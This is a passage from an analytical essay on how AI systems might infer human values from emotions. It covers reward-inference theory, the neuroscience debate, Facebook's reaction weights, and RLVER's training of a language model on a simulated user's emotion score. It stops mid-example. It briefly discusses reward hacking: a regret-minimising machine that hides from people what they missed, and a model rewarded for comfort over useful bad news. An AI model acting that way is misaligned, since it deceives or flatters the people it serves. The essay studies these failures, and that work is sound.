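A prior can also mislead. Sarma and Hay mention that the line between pets and food can blur on a farm. Suppose a farming family raises rabbits to eat, and each observation favours food by 1.5 to 1. A robot that starts out 90 per cent sure the rabbits are kept for company needs 17 observations to become 99 per cent sure they are food, compared with 12 if it starts at even odds.

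The 90 per cent figure also depends on more than the seven systems provide. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, Panksepp (2007) describes them as largely lacking objects at birth. A young rat, for instance, fears the smell of cats, but fears the sight of one only after a cat has threatened it. The CARE system therefore makes it likely that the family cares for somebody, but doesn't make it likely that the family cares for the cat. A machine would still have to infer much of what the family prefers.

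Sarma and Hay hope that shared mammalian values will also help resolve conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, they may discover that one really wants something spicy and the other wants noodles, and go to a Thai restaurant. But sharing a motive doesn't guarantee a compromise, since two parents who care equally for their children may still compete for the last place at a school.

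The two proposals can also lead to conflicting recommendations. Panksepp associates SEEKING with wanting, which Sotala does not count as a value when it occurs without liking. A gambler who no longer enjoys playing slots but can't stop may have a highly active SEEKING system. A machine that counted this activity as a value would keep him playing, while one that used Sotala's definition would not.

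### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

A prior normally matters less and less as evidence accumulates, which might suggest that a machine could start from almost anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails when a machine has to learn both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns wants into actions, with all its biases:

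behaviour = p(R)

Suppose that a diner always orders fish when the menu offers fish and beef. Two explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fish is worth +1, beef −1 | Picks the dish with the highest value | Fish |
| Fish is worth −1, beef +1 | Picks the dish with the lowest value | Fish |

Watching her order a thousand more meals does not help, because both explanations predict every order. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the machine knows what the person would do in every situation, it cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Without further assumptions, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

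Preferring the simplest explanation of a diner's choices does not reliably rule out far-fetched ones, such as that she always picks what she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The far-fetched explanation only reverses two signs, so its program is hardly any longer than the program for the original explanation. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the simplest explanations include one in which she wants nothing and merely acts, and one in which everything she does is exactly what she wanted. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex. It probably is, because it must specify her mistakes in detail, including how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate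 than for wine.

A machine therefore needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable choice. Observing behaviour cannot supply these. People must already be making such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts, rather than a fact about the person. Armstrong was replying to a reader who thought simplicity could still distinguish competent people from people who fail at everything they attempt.

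Examining how a person reaches a decision may help reveal their preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She stays in the hand either because she wants his money or because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by losing. If her decision process calculates the odds from the cards, she is probably after the money. If it predicts from Bob's confident manner that he will win, and she stays in for that reason, she wants to flatter him. The observer has to know what the parts of this process represent, and a map of the brain's emotional systems might supply some of that knowledge. This is perhaps the best argument for starting from neuroscience, as Sarma and Hay do.

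### What a look of regret adds

Emotional expressions are behaviour too, so they don't automatically avoid the problem. Suppose the diner looks sorry when her fish arrives, and that people look sorry with probability 0.8 when they get something they did not want and 0.1 when they get what they wanted. If the machine initially considers it equally likely that she wants fish or beef, her expression raises the probability that she wants beef to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89, even though she ordered fish.

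These figures, however, assume that regret marks an error. A machine without that assumption must also consider the possibility that her expressions are reversed, so that she looks sorry with probability 0.8 when she gets what she wanted and 0.1 when she does not. If the machine treats both patterns as equally likely, a diner who wants fish and a diner who wants beef both look sorry with probability 0.45, and the machine's probability for each preference returns to 0.5. Every likelihood model that connects feelings to wants, including EMPATHIC's, contains a similar assumption.

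Armstrong examines regret in a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, using the example of someone who randomly receives a sword or an iPhone and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If the machine assumes that expressions of regret are truthful, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword. It still can't conclude that the person is rational, because they may want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie. But if they can also act to get the sword, and repeatedly do, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. So simplicity becomes useful again once the machine makes the assumption about regret.

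Armstrong admits that the assumption has exceptions. A person may hide their disappointment from the relative who gave them the iPhone, and listing every such context would add enough complexity to lose much of the benefit of a simple assumption. A commenter on the post adds that if a person regrets every choice, their regret reveals nothing. Armstrong also warns that without other assumptions to balance it, this one may simply produce a machine that minimises regret. Such a machine might succeed by preventing people from finding out what they missed.

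In a second post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong uses emotion to explain why people call some behaviour a bias. Almost everybody considers it a mistake to offer less for a product after hearing a low random number. Offering less because the seller was insulting seems more reasonable, and entirely reasonable if the insult and the response will be broadcast to the world. The price could change by the same amount each time, but people think that insults and public shame matter to a person and random numbers do not. Armstrong suggests training a machine to recognise the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it tries to interpret their statements about what they value. He accepts that the details would vary between cultures.

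Sotala's definition can also serve as a normative assumption, since it specifies that liking something indicates valuing it. Researchers can test by observation whether people attach feelings to concepts and whether those feelings guide their choices, but not whether a machine should count those feelings as the person's values.

### Whether the seven systems exist

Sarma and Hay's prior also depends on a disputed claim about the brain. In 2006, Lisa Feldman Barrett argued that brain imaging and bodily measurements do not reveal a distinct signature for each emotion. On her constructionist view, people turn pleasant and unpleasant states into anger or fear by applying learned concepts.

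Panksepp replied that Barrett was relying on weak evidence. People cannot sob or lash out while lying still in a scanner, and the slow, tightly interwoven circuits deep in the brain are hard to image. He considered direct brain stimulation more informative. Stimulating essentially the same regions produces rage in rats, cats and primates, and animals learn to seek or avoid places where their brains were stimulated. Drugs also affect some of the emotional systems separately. Benzodiazepines, a class of tranquillisers, reduce fear but do little for the distress of separated young animals, while very low doses of opioids have roughly the opposite effect. Young rats play almost normally even after surgeons remove their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

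In the same journal issue, Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues replied in *Of Mice and Men* that stimulation has much less consistent effects than this suggests. In one set of experiments, rats that received stimulation of the hypothalamus ate food pellets but refused the same food as a mash, which a hungry rat would eat. When there were no pellets, some drank or gnawed wood instead. In a 1978 study of 36 patients, only 267 of 3,495 stimulations produced any mental response, and just 35 of those responses were reports of emotions such as anger or fear. The patient's personality predicted the experience better than the electrode's location did.

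The study of patients is weaker evidence against Panksepp than it looks, because the electrodes were in the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, which he does not consider a prime site for producing emotions. The rat experiments are a more serious problem. Although hunger is not one of his seven systems, they show that stimulation can produce what looks like motivated behaviour without the motive. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that a circuit for freezing is not necessarily a circuit for fear, because a rat that freezes may be afraid, surprised or generally alarmed. The drug results make it hard to believe that a single unpleasant state explains everything, although they too might separate behaviours and not feelings.

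Even an animal's choices reveal what it likes only under a normative assumption. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, define a reward as anything an animal will work for. The definition is sensible for laboratory work, but it rules out by convention the possibility that a rat presses a lever for something it dislikes.

Researchers still disagree about Panksepp's framework. Paul and Mendl report that it remains influential in animal welfare research, although his view that the deep circuits themselves produce conscious feelings is controversial. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) applies the framework to psychiatry. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), rejects a short list of basic emotions and classifies emotions by the rewards and punishments that cause them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025)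 argues that the two camps mostly ask different questions, one about how emotions evolved and the other about what causes a feeling.

A designer can use both models of emotion before knowing which is right. Suppose that a machine gives a probability of 0.5 each to a model with seven systems and a model with valence, arousal and learned concepts. However much the machine observes, the combination gives the observations at least half the probability that the better model alone would give them. The robot in the earlier example could make up this factor of two by watching the family feed its cat twice. This works only where the two models predict different behaviour, and it doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption.

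The proposal's designers were also worried about the evidence. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) noted that many published findings in psychology and biology had failed to replicate, and called for a project to repeat the key studies behind theories of human values. They suggested starting with theories of emotion and cited Barrett's doubts about the earlier research. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) called reproducibility a key obstacle and began collecting studies to check. They also added human versions of the mammalian systems, such as storytelling and giving gifts, to their list of what values consist of.

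Replication could settle whether stimulating a given site reliably produces rage or whether opioids calm separated animals, but not whether a freezing rat is afraid, because the two sides can agree on everything the rat does and still interpret it differently. Sarma and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they propose workshops and structured discussion for the main controversies as well as repeated experiments.

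### Whether emotions reveal value

Even if neuroscience identified every emotional system, a machine would still need to know whether an emotion is good evidence of what matters. Philosophers who hold the perceptual theory of emotion think it is. In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), Christine Tappolet argues that emotions are a kind of perception of value. Fear presents something as fearsome and admiration presents something as admirable, much as sight presents an apple as red. Seeing the apple gives a person a reason to believe it is red, and fear gives them a similar reason to believe they are in danger, unless something casts doubt on the perception. Sabine Döring's *Seeing What to Do* (2007) defends a related view and uses it to explain how an emotion can give someone a reason to act without further reasoning.

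Tappolet holds that an emotion can misrepresent value, as eyesight can misrepresent colour, so she can say that the person who dreads the zoo has misperceived it. Sotala instead treats the feeling attached to a concept as part of what makes it a person's value, which seems to imply that this person places a negative value on zoos.

Emotions that persist against a person's own judgement have become the main test of the perceptual theory. A passenger may know her flight is safe and still be terrified. Older theories treated an emotion as a judgement, so they had to conclude that she believes both that the flight is dangerous and that it is not. The perceptual theory compares her fear to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

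Bennett Helm turned this comparison into an objection in *Emotional Reason* (2001). Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, but the passenger's fear does seem in some way irrational. If so, her fear involves more of a commitment than a perception does. Döring answers in *The Logic of Emotional Experience* (2009) that the fear conflicts with the passenger's judgement without contradicting it, because only the judgement commits her to a claim about what is true. On her view, the fear is no more a lapse of reason than the illusion is. Tappolet instead tries to explain why the fear seems open to criticism. People can change their emotional dispositions, for example through practice or therapy, but they can do little about how the lines look, so the passenger may have reason to work on her fear.

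Tappolet's reply explains why someone might criticise the passenger for remaining afraid, but it may not explain why her fear seems unreasonable even on her first flight. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady adds another difference between emotion and perception. People expect each other to have reasons for being afraid, but they don't usually ask for someone's reasons for seeing something as red. He concludes that an emotion mainly draws attention to something that may matter and prompts the person to look for reasons. A machine could likewise treat a person's emotion as a signal to ask the person about it or look for more evidence.

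The passenger's fear is still evidence that she cares about staying alive, even though the flight is not dangerous. A machine that attached the bad feeling to flying itself might book her a two-day train journey. With reverse appraisal, it could separate her wish to be safe from her sense of danger, and help her take the flight while still respecting that wish. Even then, it might reasonably choose the train if she would rather lose two days than spend three hours in terror, since the terror is unpleasant whether or not the danger is real.

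Always trusting the judgement over the feeling would be a mistake too. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. Most readers think he is right to follow the feeling. A machine that acted on Huck's judgement would have helped return Jim to slavery. It could check the passenger's fear against accident statistics, but it could not use statistics to decide whether to trust Huck's sympathy or his conscience.

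## Facebook's weights for love, anger and other reactions

Sotala's and Sarma's machines are only proposals, but Facebook has used people's emotional responses to decide what to show them since 2016. That February, it added five emoji to the "like" button under each post: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *An exploratory study of social media users' engagement with COVID-19 vaccine-related content* traces these emoji to the six emotions that Ekman lists.

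Facebook users label their own reactions to a post, so nobody has to guess them from a face. The company still had to decide what each reaction shows about the posts a person wants to see. Krug (2016), in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*, announced that Facebook would at first treat every reaction much like a "like", as a sign that the person wanted more posts of that type. The company hoped to learn over time how to weight the reactions differently.

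### Five likes for every emotion

The later weights stayed secret until September 2021, when Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described some of them in the *Wall Street Journal* on the basis of internal documents. The *Washington Post* gave a fuller account of the reactions the following month, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The *Post*'s reporters, Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, wrote that from 2017 the ranking formula counted each of the five reactions as five likes. For likes and reactions alone, this amounts to:

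points = likes + 5 × (love + haha + wow + sad + angry)

Suppose one post gets 100 likes and another gets 30 angry reactions. The first scores 100 and the second 150, so the second ranks higher even though fewer than a third as many people responded to it. Thirty "love" reactions would also have scored 150.

The real formula is much more complicated. Facebook has said that its software can use more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely a post is to produce each kind of response. The software combines the weighted predictions into a single score for each post in each user's News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where people spend most of their time on the site.

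The company reasoned that a reaction takes one more step than a like and so shows that the post made a greater emotional impression. In 2017 Facebook was also worried because its users were posting and talking to each other less, and posts with many reactions tended to keep people engaged. It often gave new features very high weights to encourage people to use them. In public, it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

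In January 2018, Facebook announced a wider overhaul of News Feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz describe the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. The system multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, but it did not account for whether they were pleased.

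### Warnings, cuts and the effect of a zero

One employee asked whether the new weight would fill News Feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Staff also recognised that favouring controversy could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. "Haha" and "wow" reactions were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation.

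The weights made such posts harder to suppress. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the score, which made little difference to a post with a billion points.

In 2019, employees proposed cutting the weights of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero, while leaving "love" and "sad" at four times the weight of a like. Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later described this as a victory for caution, because the company had avoided distinguishing between emotions. But by giving love and anger the same positive weight, Facebook had already judged that anger shows as much interest in similar posts as love does.

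Facebook reduced the weights in stages. The last column shows how the post with 30 angry reactions scores under each weight. The competing post scores 100 from likes.

| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Score of 30 angry reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| From 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 2018 cut would not have changed the order of the two posts. By 2020, further research had shown that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers.

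After Facebook cut anger's weight to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. According to one document, users were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals in the same overhaul, and stopped counting single-character comments, for example, so the change to anger may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests the company had gained little engagement from rewarding anger.

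### What an angry reaction can mean

The formula kept the arousal in a reaction but discarded the valence, or pleasantness. The arousal was only approximate, since a mildly irritated user's click counted as much as a furious user's. *DQN-TAMER*'s table kept only whether the feeling was positive or negative. Neither system recorded what the person was angry about.

For a post about a landlord who has evicted a family, an angry reaction could mean at least three things:

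| What the reader is angry about | Does the reader want more posts like this? |
|---|---|
| The post itself, because the reader thinks it is false or unfair | Probably not |
| The landlord, because the reader agrees with the post's complaint | Probably |
| The family's suffering, because the reader sympathises with them | Hard to say |

The third reader may want somebody to help the family without wanting to read about another eviction tomorrow. A reaction can reveal what a person wants to happen, but to rank posts, Facebook needs to know what that person wants to see. Correctly inferring that the reader cares about the family would therefore not be enough to decide how to rank the next post about an eviction.

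Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to choose the angry face when they disliked something, but the formula would have counted that reaction as a reason to show them more of it.

A negative weight would have worked for those users and failed for others. Suppose 30 people react angrily to each of two posts. On the first, 18 agree with the post's complaint and 12 dislike the post. On the second, 6 agree and 24 dislike it. If everyone who agrees wants more such posts, everyone who dislikes the post wants fewer, and each person counts for five points, the first post should score 5 × (18 − 12) = 30 and the second 5 × (6 − 24) = −90. The original formula gives both posts 150, and a weight of −5 gives both −150. Any other fixed weight also gives them equal scores, because the formula counts only the angry reactions, and each post has 30. A weight of zero neither raises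 nor lowers either post, but it discards the evidence that some people valued the first one.

Facebook's employees saw this difficulty too. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A formula that penalised anger could rank a report of police violence far lower because the violence outraged its readers.

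Research on real reactions suggests that anger is often directed at something other than the post itself. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) examined 17,395 Facebook posts about other people's misfortunes. "Sad" made up 27.9 per cent of the reactions and "angry" 21.9 per cent, which the researchers interpret as sorrow and moral outrage. That is plausible for news about victims, although counts of icons cannot confirm it. "Haha" made up 19.2 per cent, so a cheerful label isn't a safe guide to what a reaction means either. "Haha" accounted for 34.0 per cent of reactions among the audiences of right-leaning outlets and 8.7 per cent among those of left-leaning ones.

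*Facebook reactions in the context of politics and social issues* (Anwar and Giglietto, 2024), a review of 64 articles, describes similar ambiguities in politics. Anger dominated reactions to political news during a Mexican election marked by violence and corruption, which gave readers many reasons to be angry besides the reporting. In another study in the review, candidates' negative posts drew more "sad" and "angry" reactions from their followers, many of whom were presumably angry at the candidates' opponents. One researcher found the pattern of reactions so complex and unstable that he urged caution in interpreting counts at all.

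The plain "like" has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Distant supervision for emotion detection using Facebook reactions* (2016) points out that a person may like what a friend wrote, or may like that the friend raised the subject while finding the linked article annoying. The added reactions helped people express what they felt, but didn't let them specify what the feeling was about.

### Was the criticism of Facebook fair?

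Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post*'s headline singled out anger although all five reactions had the same weight. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook had chosen to promote anger over happiness. Reason (2021) made the same complaint and noted that people used "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. With equal weights, love contributed about 26 times as many points as anger.

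Techdirt is right about the headline, but it wrongly describes the 2018 cut as applying only to anger. Merrill and Oremus report that the cut applied to every reaction. The totals matter less than they seem to, because Facebook ranks individual posts. A rare reaction can have a large effect if it is concentrated on a few posts, and angry reactions were much more frequent on posts that Facebook's own staff considered harmful. Because the reactions had equal weights, the formula could not distinguish angry readers from delighted ones.

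Another defence is that Facebook wanted engagement and was never trying to measure what people wanted. The documents partly support this. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares declined throughout 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually stop using the site. The overhaul did fairly well by that standard. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day.

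But Krug had said in 2016 that Facebook would infer from a reaction what a person wanted to see, and Zuckerberg presented the 2018 overhaul as a way to improve people's well-being, even if it reduced the time they spent on the site. Engagement was therefore also a measurable proxy for what people valued. When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

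The proxy also changed what people posted. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying got 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Comments and reshares probably contributed more to these effects than emoji did, since a significant comment earned six times as many points as a reaction. But a comment can be just as ambiguous as a reaction, and even a furious one counted in favour of the post's author.

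### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Facebook's documents don't show how much the posts it chose differed from what each user wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter had no emoji reactions, but it ranked tweets by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement.

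In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers separately collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm added to people's own choices about whom to follow. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

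The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's selection and the latest tweets, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. Positive numbers mean the algorithm's selection scored higher.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

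Overall, people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than the latest tweets, and they wanted its political choices less. Its choices made readers slightly happier (+0.12) but also sadder and more anxious, so the algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that stirred any strong feeling. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, which would look like approval if time were the only evidence.

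The audit doesn't prove that anger made the political tweets unwelcome, since they were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the researchers examined each feed at only one moment. People's stated preferences can also mislead, for instance if they give the answer that seems respectable. For this reason, economists have often trusted what people choose more than what they say they want.

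Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the answers. Each tweet got 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, which may have included few civil ones from the other side.

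A more recent study shows how a hostile response can be mistaken for interest. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) ranked 19 values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts in late 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15), more strongly for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

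Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement the researchers recorded, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who replies to denounce a post may therefore receive more posts to denounce. The evidence for this loop is fairly thin, since it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers say the loop still needs a causal test.

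X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted part of the explanation. In a response in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply prediction had contributed most to such posts and that angry replies had brought people more of them. X had since given the prediction a 15-fold boost on posts by friends. The change uses friendship as a clue to what a reply means, since a reply to a friend is presumably less likely to be an attack. Bier said it had greatly reduced the problem.

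### Ranking by what people say they want

Platforms can avoid some of this guesswork by asking users directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for short videos that uses more than likes and viewing time. Randomly chosen users rate on a five-point scale how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Because they rate their interest in a specific video instead of their feelings, someone who watched a frightening clip to the end can still give it a low score. Meta reports that using the answers improved engagement, retention and satisfaction.

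Few people answer such questions, so a platform has to predict everyone else's answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a ranking model trained on questionnaires that users of a short-video platform completed. In a seven-day test on live users, both satisfaction scores and viewing time rose. The researchers take the longer viewing as a sign of lasting value, but a week is too short to show that, and the questionnaires were meant to correct evidence like viewing time.

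Both results suggest that a platform can listen to what people say without losing engagement. That matters because social media companies sell advertising and have little reason to adopt a ranking that drives users away. But the tests can't show which goal a company would choose if the two conflicted. Facebook faced that choice when its staff wanted to stop favouring posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo from 2020, would not launch the change if it greatly reduced meaningful social interactions.

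In some feeds the goals clearly diverge. When young adults arranged their own news feeds for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), their feeds were less like an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds were. The participants said they wanted a range of perspectives, and they had not simply shut out opposing political views. This is more encouraging than Milli and colleagues' simulation, though the participants arranged news rather than choosing among tweets that an engagement algorithm had partly selected.

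The way a platform asks people what they want also affects the result. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48 per cent of the time, preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time and otherwise had no preference. When people instead entered their wishes through a structured manual process, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An interview may help people describe preferences they would not think to enter on a form.

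On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let people tell Facebook in their own words what they want from their feeds. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, notes that the company combines these instructions with its existing signals, and asks what happens when the two conflict. People may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. If someone asks for less politics and then writes an angry comment under a political post, Facebook must still decide whether they have changed their mind or the post is what they asked not to see.

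## Training language models on a simulated user's feelings

Facebook could collect millions of reactions a day, but researchers who want to train a language model to comfort people have much less data, because long conversations with distressed people are expensive to collect. In *RLVER* (short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent used simulated people instead. They had one language model play a troubled user and keep a running score of how that user felt, then rewarded a second model for raising the score.

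### How the simulated user works

The simulator comes from SAGE, a test for chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Each simulated user has a persona, a detailed story about what has gone wrong, and a hidden wish for the conversation. The 500 training scenarios contain eight such wishes:

| What the user secretly wants | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
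| Guidance in reflecting on their own part in it | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| An attentive listener | 63 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for something they did | 57 |

After each reply, the simulator works through a fixed list of questions. It considers what the reply was trying to express, whether that fits the user's purpose and hidden wish, what the user is thinking, and how the user feels about the reply. It then changes the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction. Finally, it writes the user's next message, which may hint at the wish but must not state it. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls very low, or when the conversation reaches a limit of eight or ten turns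 (the paper gives both figures). The reward is:

reward = final emotion score / 100

The simulator therefore works forwards from a wish to a feeling, as the gameshow model did. The model in training receives only the messages, so it has to infer the wish from the user's responses, which is a kind of reverse appraisal. But its reward doesn't include the simulator's reasoning, so a user who finishes on 70 because somebody listened produces the same reward as one who finishes there because of good advice.

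The simulator's instructions define the emotion it scores as a mixture of feeling and participation, which together show whether the user enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. By this definition, a widow who enjoys talking about her husband could score 90 while still grieving, and a man who hates hearing that he drinks too much could score 10 even if the conversation is very useful to him.

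### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator. They compared two standard training algorithms. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, makes replies more likely when they lead to a higher reward than expected, and limits how far each update can move the model. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, runs the same scenario several times and compares the results. If four conversations receive rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.6, so GRPO makes the replies in the last one more likely and those in the first two less likely.

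In some runs, the model also had to write out its thoughts before each reply. The best result came from combining this with PPO:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, with simulated users | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Casual chat, with simulated users | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

On the emotional support test, the share of conversations that ended with a perfect score rose from 2 to 42 per cent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The small model scored almost as high as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (79.9) and lost little of its other abilities. Training with PPO but without the written thoughts produced a score of 61.7, while GRPO produced 72.0 with the thoughts and 68.3 without them.

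The model's style moved from −4.5 to about +4.1 on a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy). It praised users more and used deep empathy more than eight times as often, but still rarely gave advice. This is somewhat surprising, because half of the training users wanted analysis, advice or help with self-reflection. The model seemed to learn when to give advice, though, since its advice lowered the score at the start of training and raised it by the end.

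### What "verifiable" means here

In mathematics, a verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against the correct one. There is no correct answer for how a simulated illustrator or accountant should feel, so *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such conversations "inherently non-verifiable." Wang and colleagues use "verifiable" in a weaker sense, to mean that the score follows from explicit steps that a person can read and another laboratory can repeat.

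The average score seems repeatable, though it could still be consistently too high or too low. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model three times for *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, and its average over 100 scenarios had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points.

The evidence that the score matches human feeling is thinner. *RLVER* cites a strong correlation (0.82) between SAGE's scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire counselling researchers use to measure how well a client feels understood. But no client filled in the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the simulated user's inner thoughts, which DeepSeek-V3 had also written by default. The correlation therefore shows that the model's scores agree with its own account of the user's thoughts.

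In one of the checks, four human annotators read 100 moments from conversations, with the same background information as the simulator, and judged whether the user's score should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3 per cent of the time on average, and with one another 78.5 per cent of the time. The simulator's scores therefore usually match outsiders' expectations about the direction of a feeling. The check did not test the size of the feeling, and outsiders can be wrong about both, as the comparison with people's own accounts in *CAREBench* showed.

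The simulator also relies on a language model's own theory of emotion. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, four models chose which of six emotions a character would feel, and their choices matched appraisal theory's predictions 52 to 58 per cent of the time. The choices depended heavily on whether the character thought the result was unfair and very little on who was responsible for it. The four models were small or older, so DeepSeek-V3 may do better. But a simulator with the same weakness would train a model to treat a user who blames a colleague much like one who blames herself.

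### When comfort earns more than useful bad news

Dana, an invented user, missed two deadlines and then lost a promotion to a colleague. A comforting reply would be that her manager was unfair and that anybody can miss a deadline. A more useful reply would be that she probably lost the promotion because of the missed deadlines, and that she should ask her manager now what she needs to show before the next round of promotions in March.

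Suppose Dana's score starts at 40 and the model takes the same approach in four replies. The table shows the results for two versions of Dana with different hidden wishes. The changes per reply are invented but stay within the simulator's limits.

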